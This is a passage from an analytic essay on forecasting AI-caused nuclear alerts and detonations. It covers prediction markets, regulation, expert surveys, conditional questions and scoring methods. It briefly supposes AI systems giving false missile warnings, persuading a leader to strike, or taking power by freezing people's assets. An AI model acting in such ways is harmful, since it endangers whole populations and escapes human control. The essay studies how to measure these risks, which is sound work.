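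The possibility of catastrophe has the opposite effect and lowers prices. A trader who expects a full-scale nuclear war has no reason to buy YES, because after such a war there may be no exchange, no bank and nothing to buy. This effect grows with the severity of the event and would not apply to a question about a false alarm that ended harmlessly, so a market on AI-caused alerts and a market on AI-caused war could both be wrong in different directions.

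The Metaculus questions about accidental and inadvertent detonations also had few forecasters, 19 and 21, compared with 960 on whether a detonation would kill ten people in 2024.

### Polymarket's detonation market

In March 2026, Polymarket removed a real-money market on nuclear detonation. Polymarket had listed "Nuclear weapon detonation by...?" since November 2025, with deadlines at the end of March, June and December 2026. According to Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, traders bet only $10,000 on Friday, February 27, before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. By Tuesday, March 3, daily volume was almost $244,000 and the total was more than $830,000. That day Polymarket advertised the market on X, giving a 22 percent chance of a detonation by the end of the year, and critics attacked it for letting people profit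 from a nuclear explosion. By the next morning the company had archived the market, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026), and deleted the post.

Polymarket gave no reason and did not answer Futurism's request for comment. Press coverage mostly blames the backlash, which is plausible given the timing. Critics mainly objected that nobody should make money from mass death and that officials and soldiers could trade on secrets. The second concern had some basis, because in February Israeli authorities had arrested several citizens and reservists on suspicion of using classified information to bet on the airstrikes against Iran in June 2025.

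The company had recently defended its other markets on the war. The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* quotes its statement that people affected by the attacks had dozens of questions and that prediction markets could answer them in ways that television news could not. Dustin Gouker, a prediction market analyst, replied that any small benefit from knowing the probability of nuclear use does not justify letting people speculate on it. He added that a thinly traded market can send false signals.

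Gouker's point about false signals looks right for this market. The price was 22 percent after a weekend of bombing and a few days of heavy trading. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2 percent chance of a detonation before 2027. TAG24's *Polymarket takes down shocking bet on nuclear detonation after widespread condemnation* confirms that the market would have paid out on any nuclear explosion, including a test, while Metaculus excluded tests. The possibility of a North Korean test could explain some of the gap, but probably not a factor of eleven. Parameter's *Polymarket shuts down nuclear weapon detonation prediction markets amid controversy*, a brief trade report, puts the peak price of a 2023 market at 19 percent and the usual price of the 2025 one near 12 percent. Both years ended without a detonation, but that doesn't prove the prices wrong. If both had been right, the chance of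 two NOs would still have been 71 percent.

Inside information would be a larger problem for a market on AI-caused alerts, because the people who know that a warning system has malfunctioned are the officers on duty and the engineers who maintain it. Unless they trade, the price reflects outsiders' guesses. Their trades could make it very accurate, but somebody would have to commit a crime, and foreign intelligence services would learn from a sudden jump in the price that something had gone wrong.

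Archiving the market also left no record of it on Polymarket's site, according to 404 Media, although many older markets that have already paid out are still there. Researchers who want to compare Polymarket's nuclear prices with outcomes have therefore lost one of the few examples.

A month later, Polymarket took down another war market, a bet on American pilots shot down in Iran, and this time said the bet should not have been posted (Rogelberg, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*, April 6, 2026).

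### American rules on war contracts

Exchanges that operate in the United States face legal limits too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, to ban contracts on unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The law firm Cahill says the commission's 2011 rule banned all five categories without defining them, and that nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute.

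In June 2026 the commission proposed a replacement, CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which set out when a contract "involves" one of the activities. In an example from The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*, a bet on whether Islamic State will kill more than ten civilians in an attack in Baghdad involves terrorism, but the proposal treats a bet on better airport screening differently. Contracts that involve war were "highly likely" to be against the public interest, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Proposes New Rules for Event Contracts on Prediction Markets*.

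The commission approved the final rule on December 4, 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the rule gives the commission 90 days to review a contract and the power to block it. The rule takes effect after 60 days, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026).

If the commission applies the rule as it described the proposal, a market on a nuclear attack started by an AI error would almost certainly count as a war contract. A market on whether the Pentagon will publish a promise to keep humans in control would probably not, because a document would settle it. A market on bombers starting their engines after a false warning is harder to classify, because the contract is about the fear of a war and no war occurs. The rule does not cover Metaculus or Manifold, where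 no real money changes hands. Futurism notes that Polymarket's international site is also outside US trading law for now, although Americans often use it by hiding their location.

### How far skilled people disagree

Better funding and more forecasters would not remove the uncertainty, because leading experts on nuclear risk and the forecasters with the best records on other subjects disagree enormously even on nuclear questions that don't involve AI.

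The largest survey of specialists comes from Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute. For this survey, Williams and colleagues recruited experts with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. They wrote directly to 514 people, and 110 experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first survey. It ran from March to May 2024, and a second survey, about policies, ran from June to August. The median participant spent nine hours on both surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

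The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. A sample of 401 members of the American public gave 10 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. Those who gave high estimates cited tension between nuclear powers, proliferation and new military technology. Those who gave low ones cited deterrence and the absence of nuclear use since 1945, and some thought that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at cities.

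The survey also included questions about smaller events before 2030, using the same three kinds of detonation as the Metaculus questions. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of each group's forecasts.

| Detonation before 2030, excluding tests | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1.0% (0.1–10%) | 0.5% (0.1–2%) |
| Inadvertent: a state wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% (0.1–10%) | 0.1% (0.01–0.5%) |
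| Accidental: a weapon explodes without leaders' direction | 1.0% (0.01–10%) | 0.05% (0.01–0.3%) |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of 2 for deliberate attacks, 13 for inadvertent attacks and 20 for accidents. An AI fault would cause an inadvertent or accidental detonation, so the groups disagree most about the kinds of event a question on AI would cover. Among the experts alone, the middle half of estimates for accidents spans a factor of a thousand.

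It isn't clear which group to believe. Superforecasters have the better record, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for such skill comes from forecasts made one to six months ahead. Experts know more about the weapons, but they may have chosen the field because they already worried about them, and Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts have career reasons to exaggerate the dangers they study. A difference in general outlook doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the two groups did not differ significantly when asked to choose between statements on deterrence, retaliation, disarmament and nuclear energy. Part of the gap may come from habits with small numbers, since experts may naturally write "very unlikely" as 1 percent, while superforecasters have practice with fractions of a percent.

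Because the main question can't resolve before the 2040s unless the catastrophe happens, Williams and colleagues also asked every participant to predict the median expert's forecast. This method, reciprocal scoring, gives an early measure of accuracy, and earlier research found that it can produce forecasts as accurate as those people make when they expect to be scored against the actual outcome. But if the field as a whole is wrong about AI in warning systems, a participant who predicts the experts' median perfectly will get an excellent score even though that median is a bad forecast.

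The spread also makes a small crowd's median unreliable. If opinions follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with roughly the median and spread of these experts, the median of twenty forecasts would fall between about 1.5 and 16 percent 95 percent of the time. With 960 forecasts, that range would narrow to about 4 to 6 percent. The two Metaculus questions on accidental and inadvertent detonations have crowds close to the smaller size, although people there can see one another's forecasts, which pulls them together without making them better informed.

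A second project asked about specific crises. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three one-day workshops in 2024 on conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, experts on the countries and high-skill forecasters. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from one rung of a ladder to the next:

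- the initial crisis
- 100 more deaths
- the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- the United States uses one
- the adversary uses one against a US state

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the chance of an all-out war. In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of that chance differed by twenty orders of magnitude. The Carnegie Endowment illustrates the gap by imagining that the crisis starts afresh every second. An all-out war would then occur after about 11 seconds on average by one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the current age of the universe by another's.

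Forecasts of events that require many steps can easily differ widely. A forecaster who gives each of five steps a 10 percent chance ends up at one in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1 percent ends up at one in ten billion. A question about AI involvement also depends on several steps: the software makes an error, the officers believe it, the leaders act on it, and the public finds out.

Individual participants also seemed overconfident about the route to war. In discussion, most of them stressed how uncertain escalation is, but their forecasts implied a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would follow the path they thought most likely, out of sixteen. They disagreed about which path that was. As a group, they picked between five and eight different paths as the most likely for every scenario.

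Some of the results were less chaotic. About two-thirds of the answers implied that a war would more likely stop after first use than escalate to an all-out exchange. Participants in the three workshops also implied, fairly consistently, that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that fewer than 100 additional people had died by then. The Carnegie Endowment concludes that preventing early alerts deserves more attention. A false AI warning would do its harm at that stage, although the workshops did not examine AI.

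Carnegie Endowment argues that the disagreement arises because nobody knows how escalation works, not because of forecasting as a method. It is probably right about most of the disagreement, but its account of the workshops suggests that the method also contributed. Some participants still struggled with conditional probabilities after practicing them, and the crises had no time limit. Carnegie Endowment also says that the difference between one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion probably means nothing, because both amount to "it won't happen".

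Expertise also did not predict who gave high or low estimates, whereas Williams and colleagues found a fivefold gap between experts and superforecasters. These findings don't conflict, because a fivefold gap would not be detectable among 36 people whose answers differ by many powers of ten.

Small groups of excellent forecasters also disagree widely. In March 2022, eight people with strong records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill someone in London during the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005 percent to 0.02 percent, a four-million-fold difference.

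Governments still act on such numbers. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that in the fall of 2022, US intelligence agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded his troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. The Carnegie Endowment recommends that forecasters give at most one significant figure, and that officials ask for the range of individual estimates behind any consensus.

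### What a low forecast can mean

Adding AI to the question multiplies one uncertain number by another. Take the medians for an inadvertent detonation before 2030, which are 1.3 percent for experts and 0.1 percent for superforecasters. Nobody knows what share of such detonations would be AI-caused. A skeptic might say 5 percent and a worried engineer 50 percent:

highest: 0.013 × 0.5 = 0.65 percent

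lowest: 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005 percent

The results differ by a factor of 130, even before allowing for the chance that investigators never establish the cause. The lower forecast couldn't be entered on Metaculus, which accepts nothing below 0.1 percent. When a question closes at that floor, as the two fatal-detonation questions did, forecasters' actual estimates may be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a billion.

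Low forecasts also fall as the deadline approaches because less time remains for a qualifying event to happen. If the risk stays at 1 percent a year, a five-year question should open at 4.9 percent and stand at 1 percent when a year remains. On a graph, that fall can look like a decline in the annual risk. Asking the same question every year, with the same length of time to run, would show whether forecasters think the danger is shrinking.

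How informative a low forecast is depends mostly on how visible the event would be. The public would learn of a nuclear detonation over a city almost immediately, so a low forecast from a large crowd shows that those people think a detonation is unlikely, though it leaves open whether AI would be to blame if one happened. A forecast about a false alarm inside a command center is much less informative. If only one in fifty AI-caused alarms became public before the question closed, a forecaster who thought such an alarm was 50 percent likely would correctly answer 1 percent.

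## Linked questions, proxies and expert panels

A single forecast for an AI-caused detonation combines several judgments, such as how likely a detonation is and how likely AI is to have caused it. Forecasters can also make these judgments separately and check some of them without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Splitting the forecast

The simplest split uses a conditional question, which counts only if a stated event happens first. One question asks whether a nuclear weapon will detonate, and the other asks whether AI caused the detonation, if there is one:

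P(AI-caused detonation) = P(detonation) × P(AI caused it | detonation)

A specialist in Russian strategy may have a good estimate of the first number, and a software engineer may have a good estimate of the second. Someone who believes the numbers are 2 percent and 3 percent can also submit both to Metaculus, but not their product, 0.06 percent, which is below the platform's floor.

The multiplication works only if both questions concern the same event, and these two Metaculus questions don't. In November 2025, 501 people answering tetraspace's question gave a 25 percent chance of a detonation "as an act of war" by 2050. In December 2024, 15 people gave a 21 percent chance that the first non-test detonation by 2050 would be accidental or unauthorized. Multiplying the two gives about 5 percent, but this isn't the chance of an accidental detonation, because the 25 percent covers only acts of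 war and so excludes accidents.

The events can be made to match with an assumption. If every first detonation that isn't an accident counts as an act of war, the 25 percent covers the remaining 79 percent of cases:

any non-test detonation: 0.25 / 0.79 ≈ 32 percent

accidental first detonation: 0.21 × 0.32 ≈ 6.6 percent

The two forecasts still come from different dates and different crowds. By November 2025, when the larger crowd gave its 25 percent, the smaller one had gained four people and its forecast had fallen from 21 to 10 percent. With 10 percent, the same calculation gives 2.8 percent. Even large crowds on one platform can disagree about nearly the same event. That month, the median forecast from 150 people for the number of weapons detonated offensively by 2050 was 1.02. Read literally, that means about even odds of at least one, twice the figure for an act of war. Nobody appears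 to have asked what share of accidents AI would cause, so none of these calculations gives a probability for an accident caused by AI.

Asking the same people both questions on the same day removes most of these problems if the organizers multiply each person's answers before taking the median. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a detonation at 10, 1 and 5 percent, and the chance that AI caused it, if it happens, at 2, 20 and 10 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 percent, with a median of 0.2 percent. Multiplying the median answers to each question, 5 and 10 percent, gives 0.5 percent, more than double the figure for two of the three forecasters.

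### What happens when the condition is not met

If the condition never occurs, the platform annuls the question. Metaculus' *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021) asked whether the platform's own forecast would have risen above 20 percent for at least a day in the week before the detonation. The 87 forecasters gave a 50 percent chance, and the middle half of their answers ran from 30 to 60 percent. This suggests that Metaculus users had only moderate confidence that their forecast would have given warning. No such detonation happened, so the question was annulled and there is no way to check whether they were right.

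Annulment also weakens the incentive to forecast carefully. If a question has only a 1 percent chance of counting, the average Brier penalty for any error is a hundred times smaller. Someone who says 60 percent when the true probability is 70 percent loses only 0.0001 on average, so a forecaster who wants a good score would do better to work on other questions.

A question writer can get a conditional probability without asking a conditional question, by asking for the probability of the condition and the probability that both events happen, then dividing the second by the first. Prediction markets supply both numbers whenever they list one event with several deadlines. Frances reports in *US Iran Polymarket Odds* that in mid-October 2026, traders gave the ceasefire between the United States and Iran an 80 percent chance of lasting through October and a 57 percent chance of lasting through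 November 15. Dividing 57 by 80 gives a 71 percent chance that a ceasefire still in place at the end of October would last through November 15. Both contracts resolve whether or not the ceasefire lasts.

For AI, the two questions would be about a detonation from any cause and an AI-caused detonation. The method gives the wrong ratio when the probability of an AI-caused detonation is tiny. If a crowd estimates a 1 percent chance of any detonation and a 0.02 percent chance of an AI-caused one, the ratio should be 2 percent. But Metaculus would record the smaller probability as 0.1 percent, making the ratio 10 percent.

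Readers may also mistake conditional forecasts for claims about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is certain that mandates save lives may still expect more deaths if the government imposes one, because governments are more likely to do so when the pandemic is severe. Forecasts about warning systems have the same problem. A state may install machine learning in its warning system because it feels threatened, and a threatened state may also have more false alarms. Forecasts of false alarms with and without the software would then differ even if the software had no effect.

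### Choosing precursors

A proxy question asks about an observable event that stands in for one too rare or too secret to ask about directly. Forecasters already use precursors in crises. Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap* (2025) summarizes a 2025 event where James Newport of the Swift Centre, a forecasting organization, described breaking a nuclear conflict into precursor events. His group had produced forecasts within 12 hours on tensions between India and Pakistan and on the conflict between Israel and Iran. At that speed, forecasters have to rely on judgment to choose the precursors.

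The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to choose them systematically. In McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, the final question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, in four steps:

1. The interviewee gave a probability for the final question.
2. He or she named an event, at least 10 percent likely, that would change that probability a lot.
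3. The interviewee gave a new probability on the assumption that the event had happened.
4. They then repeated this for later dates, by default 2030, 2050 and 2070, which produced a branching chain of warning signs.

A separate team turned these ideas into 75 resolvable questions. They considered several versions of each question, looked for cases in which it would wrongly resolve YES or NO, and adjusted thresholds that made the answer too predictable. For example, they replaced "AI takes power from people" with a list of measurable events, such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of a country's population for more than a year. Contributors could win $1,000 for one of the most informative questions.

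Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds about extinction. The researchers combined the two estimates into a measure called value of information. An event scores low if it almost certainly won't happen or if it wouldn't change the forecasters' minds. The researchers report the score as a percentage of the maximum, which is roughly the share of a person's uncertainty about the final question that learning whether the event happened would remove on average.

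Nine of 13 new questions were more informative than all ten of a set of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths without an effective response, scored 6.34 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best popular question.

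The comparison somewhat favors the method, because platforms don't select questions for what they reveal about extinction. Eight raters is a small group, and they made some of their forecasts in a minute or less. More importantly, value of information measures what would change the raters' minds, which may not be what predicts the outcome. If all eight are wrong about how AI could become dangerous, the method will pick the wrong warning signs. It also takes considerable resources, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

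The same approach could rank precursors of an AI-caused detonation. One simple way to calculate the share of uncertainty removed is

[p(a − u)² + (1 − p)(b − u)²] / [u(1 − u)]

where u is the current forecast for the final event, p is the chance of the precursor, and a and b are the forecasts for the final event if the precursor does or doesn't happen. The figures below are invented and start from a 0.5 percent chance of an AI-caused detonation by 2045.

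| Precursor | Its chance | Final forecast if it happens | Final forecast if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another state promises that humans will decide on nuclear use | 50% | 0.45% | 0.55% | 0.005% |
| A state reveals machine learning in its missile-warning software | 40% | 0.7% | 0.37% | 0.05% |
| The public learns that an AI error moved nuclear forces | 5% | 2% | 0.42% | 0.24% |

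On these numbers, the question about a false alarm is nearly 50 times as informative as the question about a promise, although the false alarm will probably never happen. The promise question is the easiest to resolve, which is one reason platforms have asked about promises, but its answer barely changes the final forecast. Even the false alarm question removes only 0.25 percent of the uncertainty, so question writers shouldn't expect any single proxy to remove much of it.

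The Forecasting Research Institute has also put its extinction question online with four of the best indicators. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) links each indicator to the extinction question with a conditional pair, in which forecasters answer once assuming the indicator event happens and once assuming it doesn't. One half of every pair will eventually lapse. The other can't resolve YES until extinction, when nobody would be left to score it, so the pairs measure opinions and will never produce a useful accuracy record. Pairs that ended in a single detonation could be scored, because there would be people left to do it.

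### A council that rules by judgment

Some questions, like whether AI caused an alert, require judgment. A resolution council is a panel that decides them by its own best estimate when there is no other resolution source. Question writers have proposed councils for questions such as how much the Chinese government spends on training AI, where no reliable official figure is likely to appear.

For a nuclear question, the organizers could appoint five people before forecasting starts, perhaps two specialists in warning systems, two machine-learning engineers and a former intelligence analyst. The organizers would also publish the causal test and a cutoff date for new evidence. Each panelist would read the evidence alone, write down a probability that AI caused the event and give reasons. The question could then resolve to the median probability. If the panel's median for a false alarm were 33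 percent, for example, the question could resolve to 33 percent instead of being forced to NO.

The direct cost is modest, mostly fees and the trouble of replacing members over a period of ten years or more. The weaknesses are harder to pay for:

- The council may know no more than the forecasters. If a government keeps its logs secret, five experts will be reading the same newspaper article as everyone else.
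- Forecasters will predict the council instead of the event. If the members are known to distrust AI, the forecasts will be higher.
- Agreement can be misleading. If each of five members independently has an 80 percent chance of being right, a majority vote is right 94 percent of the time. If they all rely on one mistaken report, five votes are worth no more than one.

### What it means to "enter" Iran

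In April 2026, a different kind of panel had to interpret a Polymarket contract that asked whether US forces would enter Iran by April 30. The contract drew $269 million in bets, according to The Week's *Amid US-Iran stalemate, $269 million question divides Polymarket* (2026), and traders treated it as a guide to the chance of a ground operation. On April 3, American special forces entered Iran to rescue a crew member of a downed F-15E fighter, and someone proposed that the answer was YES.

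According to the rules quoted on NexusFi, a trading forum, personnel had to "deliberately enter the terrestrial territory of Iran for operational purposes", whether military or humanitarian. Special forces counted, but pilots who had been shot down did not, so the rescue team clearly qualified. Jan Czarnocki, a Swiss lawyer who had bet on NO, objected that the contract was meant to measure the chance of "serious military intervention". He was probably right about what most traders had in mind, but the rules didn't include that condition. Another Polymarket contract, on an American invasion by the end of 2026, requires an offensive aimed at taking control of part of Iran's territory, so the rescue would not have counted.

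Traders disputed the proposed YES resolution twice. On April 8, a group that The Week calls a jury ruled that the rescue counted, and *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) records that the contract resolved YES on April 9 through UMA's "optimistic oracle". The jury and the oracle are parts of the same system. The oracle handles Polymarket's proposals and disputes, and a second dispute can send the question to a vote by holders of UMA tokens. A ruling after two disputes is consistent with such a vote.

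Disputes are rare. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed answers, about 1 percent, and 1,549 occasions on which a market's creator clarified its rules. Most of the clarifications that Nechepurenko could match came after the oracle had received a formal request to settle the market but before anyone had proposed an answer. Clarifying rules this late is more flexible than Metaculus' practice of leaving open questions alone, but it makes the question less stable.

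Token holders have a different incentive from council members when they vote on a dispute. Each vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). The penalty encourages them to vote for what they expect the others to choose, which is usually the truth when the facts are clear. When the dispute is about the meaning of a word, the answer that counts as right is whatever most of the voting power supports.

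Yellow's *Polymarket Freezes $345M Iran Bet Over One Word*, about a later dispute over whether a peace deal with Iran was "permanent", reports an analysis of more than 6,400 voting addresses in which nine held about half of the voting power. The addresses' owners are anonymous and may bet on the outcome they vote on. Traders can also keep trading during a dispute, as Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* notes, so the price becomes a forecast of the vote rather than of events.

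A smaller case from the same spring more closely resembles the problem of secret nuclear incidents. A Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any before May 31. According to the Turkish article *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı*, some traders argued that it had sold in time but disclosed the sale in an official filing only after the deadline. The token holders settled the contract as NO. A question about false alarms could also resolve NO if a government admits to one a week after the deadline, unless the rules set a separate reporting deadline.

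For a nuclear question, a named council is a better choice than a vote by token holders. Token holders could at least compare the terms of the Iran contract with public facts about a rescue, but deciding whether an officer would have raised the alarm without an AI system takes technical knowledge they may not have. A large bettor with many votes would also be a worse judge than an expert with a known bias.

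### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring, which Williams and colleagues used in their nuclear survey, scores forecasts without needing a verdict. In its full form, organizers divide people with strong forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. Because each forecaster expects the other group to be skilled, their best strategy should be to work out the right answer.

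Asking forecasters to predict each other's answers can also produce bad forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if all three submit the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all submit zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the research, and that careful research leads to the same number, they can no longer expect to win by guessing. The method therefore depends on the participants' reputation for effort as well as for accuracy.

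Their first experiment tested the method on questions that did resolve. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people through an online survey service and kept 1,284 after removing those who failed checks or rushed. Participants answered ten questions about outcomes on June 30, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scores, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of 17 superforecasters, and a control group knew that nobody would score their answers. The superforecasters made their own forecasts under the Brier score.

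In the table, lower numbers mean smaller errors, and zero is the control group's average error.

| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For the central forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as the Brier score (p = 0.40), and both did better than no scoring. When people also had to say how high or low the outcome might be, the Brier group was slightly but significantly better (p = 0.03). The second result matters more for nuclear risk, where the main concern is unlikely extremes.

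The superforecasters whom participants in the experiment tried to predict were competing for accuracy on events that would happen within four weeks. A panel on AI-caused launches has no such outcomes to check its forecasts against, and the experiment doesn't show that the method works when nobody can check the answer.

The second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams couldn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020). Despite this agreement, their forecasts of the number of deaths were far too low. Their combined median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and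 nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their true beliefs, and the other seven said they had sometimes adjusted their forecasts, by about 15 percent on average. For nuclear questions, the most serious reason a participant might do this is private information, because someone who knows a fact that the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the fact, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them miss it. But if the fact is a classified false alarm, each person's chance might be 0.1 percent. The whole team would then miss it 95 percent of the time, and reciprocal scoring would reward an insider for forecasting as if the alarm had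 never happened.

Its advantage is that it can score forecasts of what would have happened otherwise. Participants could estimate the chance that a false warning moves a state's nuclear forces in the next five years, then estimate it again assuming that the state removes all machine learning from its warning software tomorrow and changes nothing else. Specifying "tomorrow" stops forecasters from wondering what crisis might have prompted the removal. If the first answer is 6 percent and the second 8 percent, the forecasters think that AI prevents more of these alarms than it causes, which a question about AI-caused alarms can't show.

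Reciprocal scoring could also speed up the search for good forecasters. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guessing, and the Good Judgment Project took nine months to collect enough results. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes using reciprocal scoring to judge questions and explanations as well as forecasts, but says the gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

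### Six linked questions

The designs work better together because each can cover a question that the others can't. The questions below cover January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2031, unless they give another date. They use the definition of AI and the reporting deadline (January 1, 2034) from the specimen question on false alarms. The forecasts are invented.

| | Question | How to score it | Forecast |
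|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By the end of 2028, will public evidence show that a nuclear-armed state uses AI to interpret missile-warning data? | Ordinary resolution | 40% |
| 2 | Will a nuclear-armed state move its nuclear forces because of a false missile warning, whatever the cause? | Ordinary resolution | 9% |
| 3 | If so, would the forces have stayed put had every AI system in the chain given a correct output? | Council of five | 45% if question 1 is YES, 20% if NO |
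| 4 | Will a nuclear weapon detonate other than in a test? | Ordinary resolution | 5% |
| 5 | If so, did leaders order the first such detonation on false information, or did it happen without a valid order? | Council of five | 20% |
| 6 | If either is true, was it AI-caused? | Reciprocal scoring now, and the council if the case arises | 25% |

The first three questions give the chance of an AI-caused alert. Question 3 has two forecasts, so the answer to question 1 determines how much weight each one gets:

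P(AI caused it | forces moved) = 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.30

P(AI-caused alert) = 0.09 × 0.30 = 2.7 percent

This assumes that a false alarm is equally likely whether question 1 resolves YES or NO. A forecaster who thinks AI makes false alarms rarer should also give separate forecasts for question 2 under each answer. The forecast for question 3 stays at 20 percent even without public evidence of AI, because a state may be using it secretly. If forecasters learned today that question 1 would resolve YES, the chance of an AI-caused alert would rise to about 4 percent. If they learned it would resolve NO, the chance would fall to 1.8 percent. Question 1 is therefore useful years before anyone knows the answers to the others.

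The last three questions give the chance of an AI-caused detonation:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.25 percent, or one in 400

The two halves of the set can also be checked against each other, which can expose conflicts that a single forecast of 0.25 percent would hide. Suppose that half of the cases in question 5 would begin with a false missile warning. The probability of such a case is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. Those cases would all count in question 2 as well, since a launch moves nuclear forces. The forecasts therefore imply that about one in 18 publicly known false warnings that move nuclear forces would end in a detonation. Forces moved at least three times in 1979 and 1980 without any launch. A forecaster who therefore thinks that one in 18 is far too high has to lower the forecast for question 4 or 5, raise the one for question 2, or decide that false missile warnings make up less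 than half of the cases.

The final number is still rough. If the forecasts for questions 4, 5 and 6 could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product could easily be off by a factor of about seven (3 to the power of √3), giving a range of 0.04 to 1.7 percent. If a shared bias pushes all three in the same direction, the error could reach a factor of 27.

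On these forecasts, question 3 has a 9 percent chance of counting, question 5 has a 5 percent chance and question 6 has a 1 percent chance. The platform will most likely annul all three and resolve questions 2 and 4 as NO, and only question 1's answer is in much doubt. Organizers would need to budget for reciprocal scoring on questions 3 and 5 too, or forecasters would have almost no reason to put effort into them.

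The set also leaves out the case where an AI adviser with accurate information persuades a president to strike first. The order would be valid and not based on false information, so question 5 would resolve NO and question 6 would never open. Asking question 6 about every detonation would include this case, but the council would then have to judge whether the president would have ordered the strike without the advice, which is harder than judging whether software misread a sensor.
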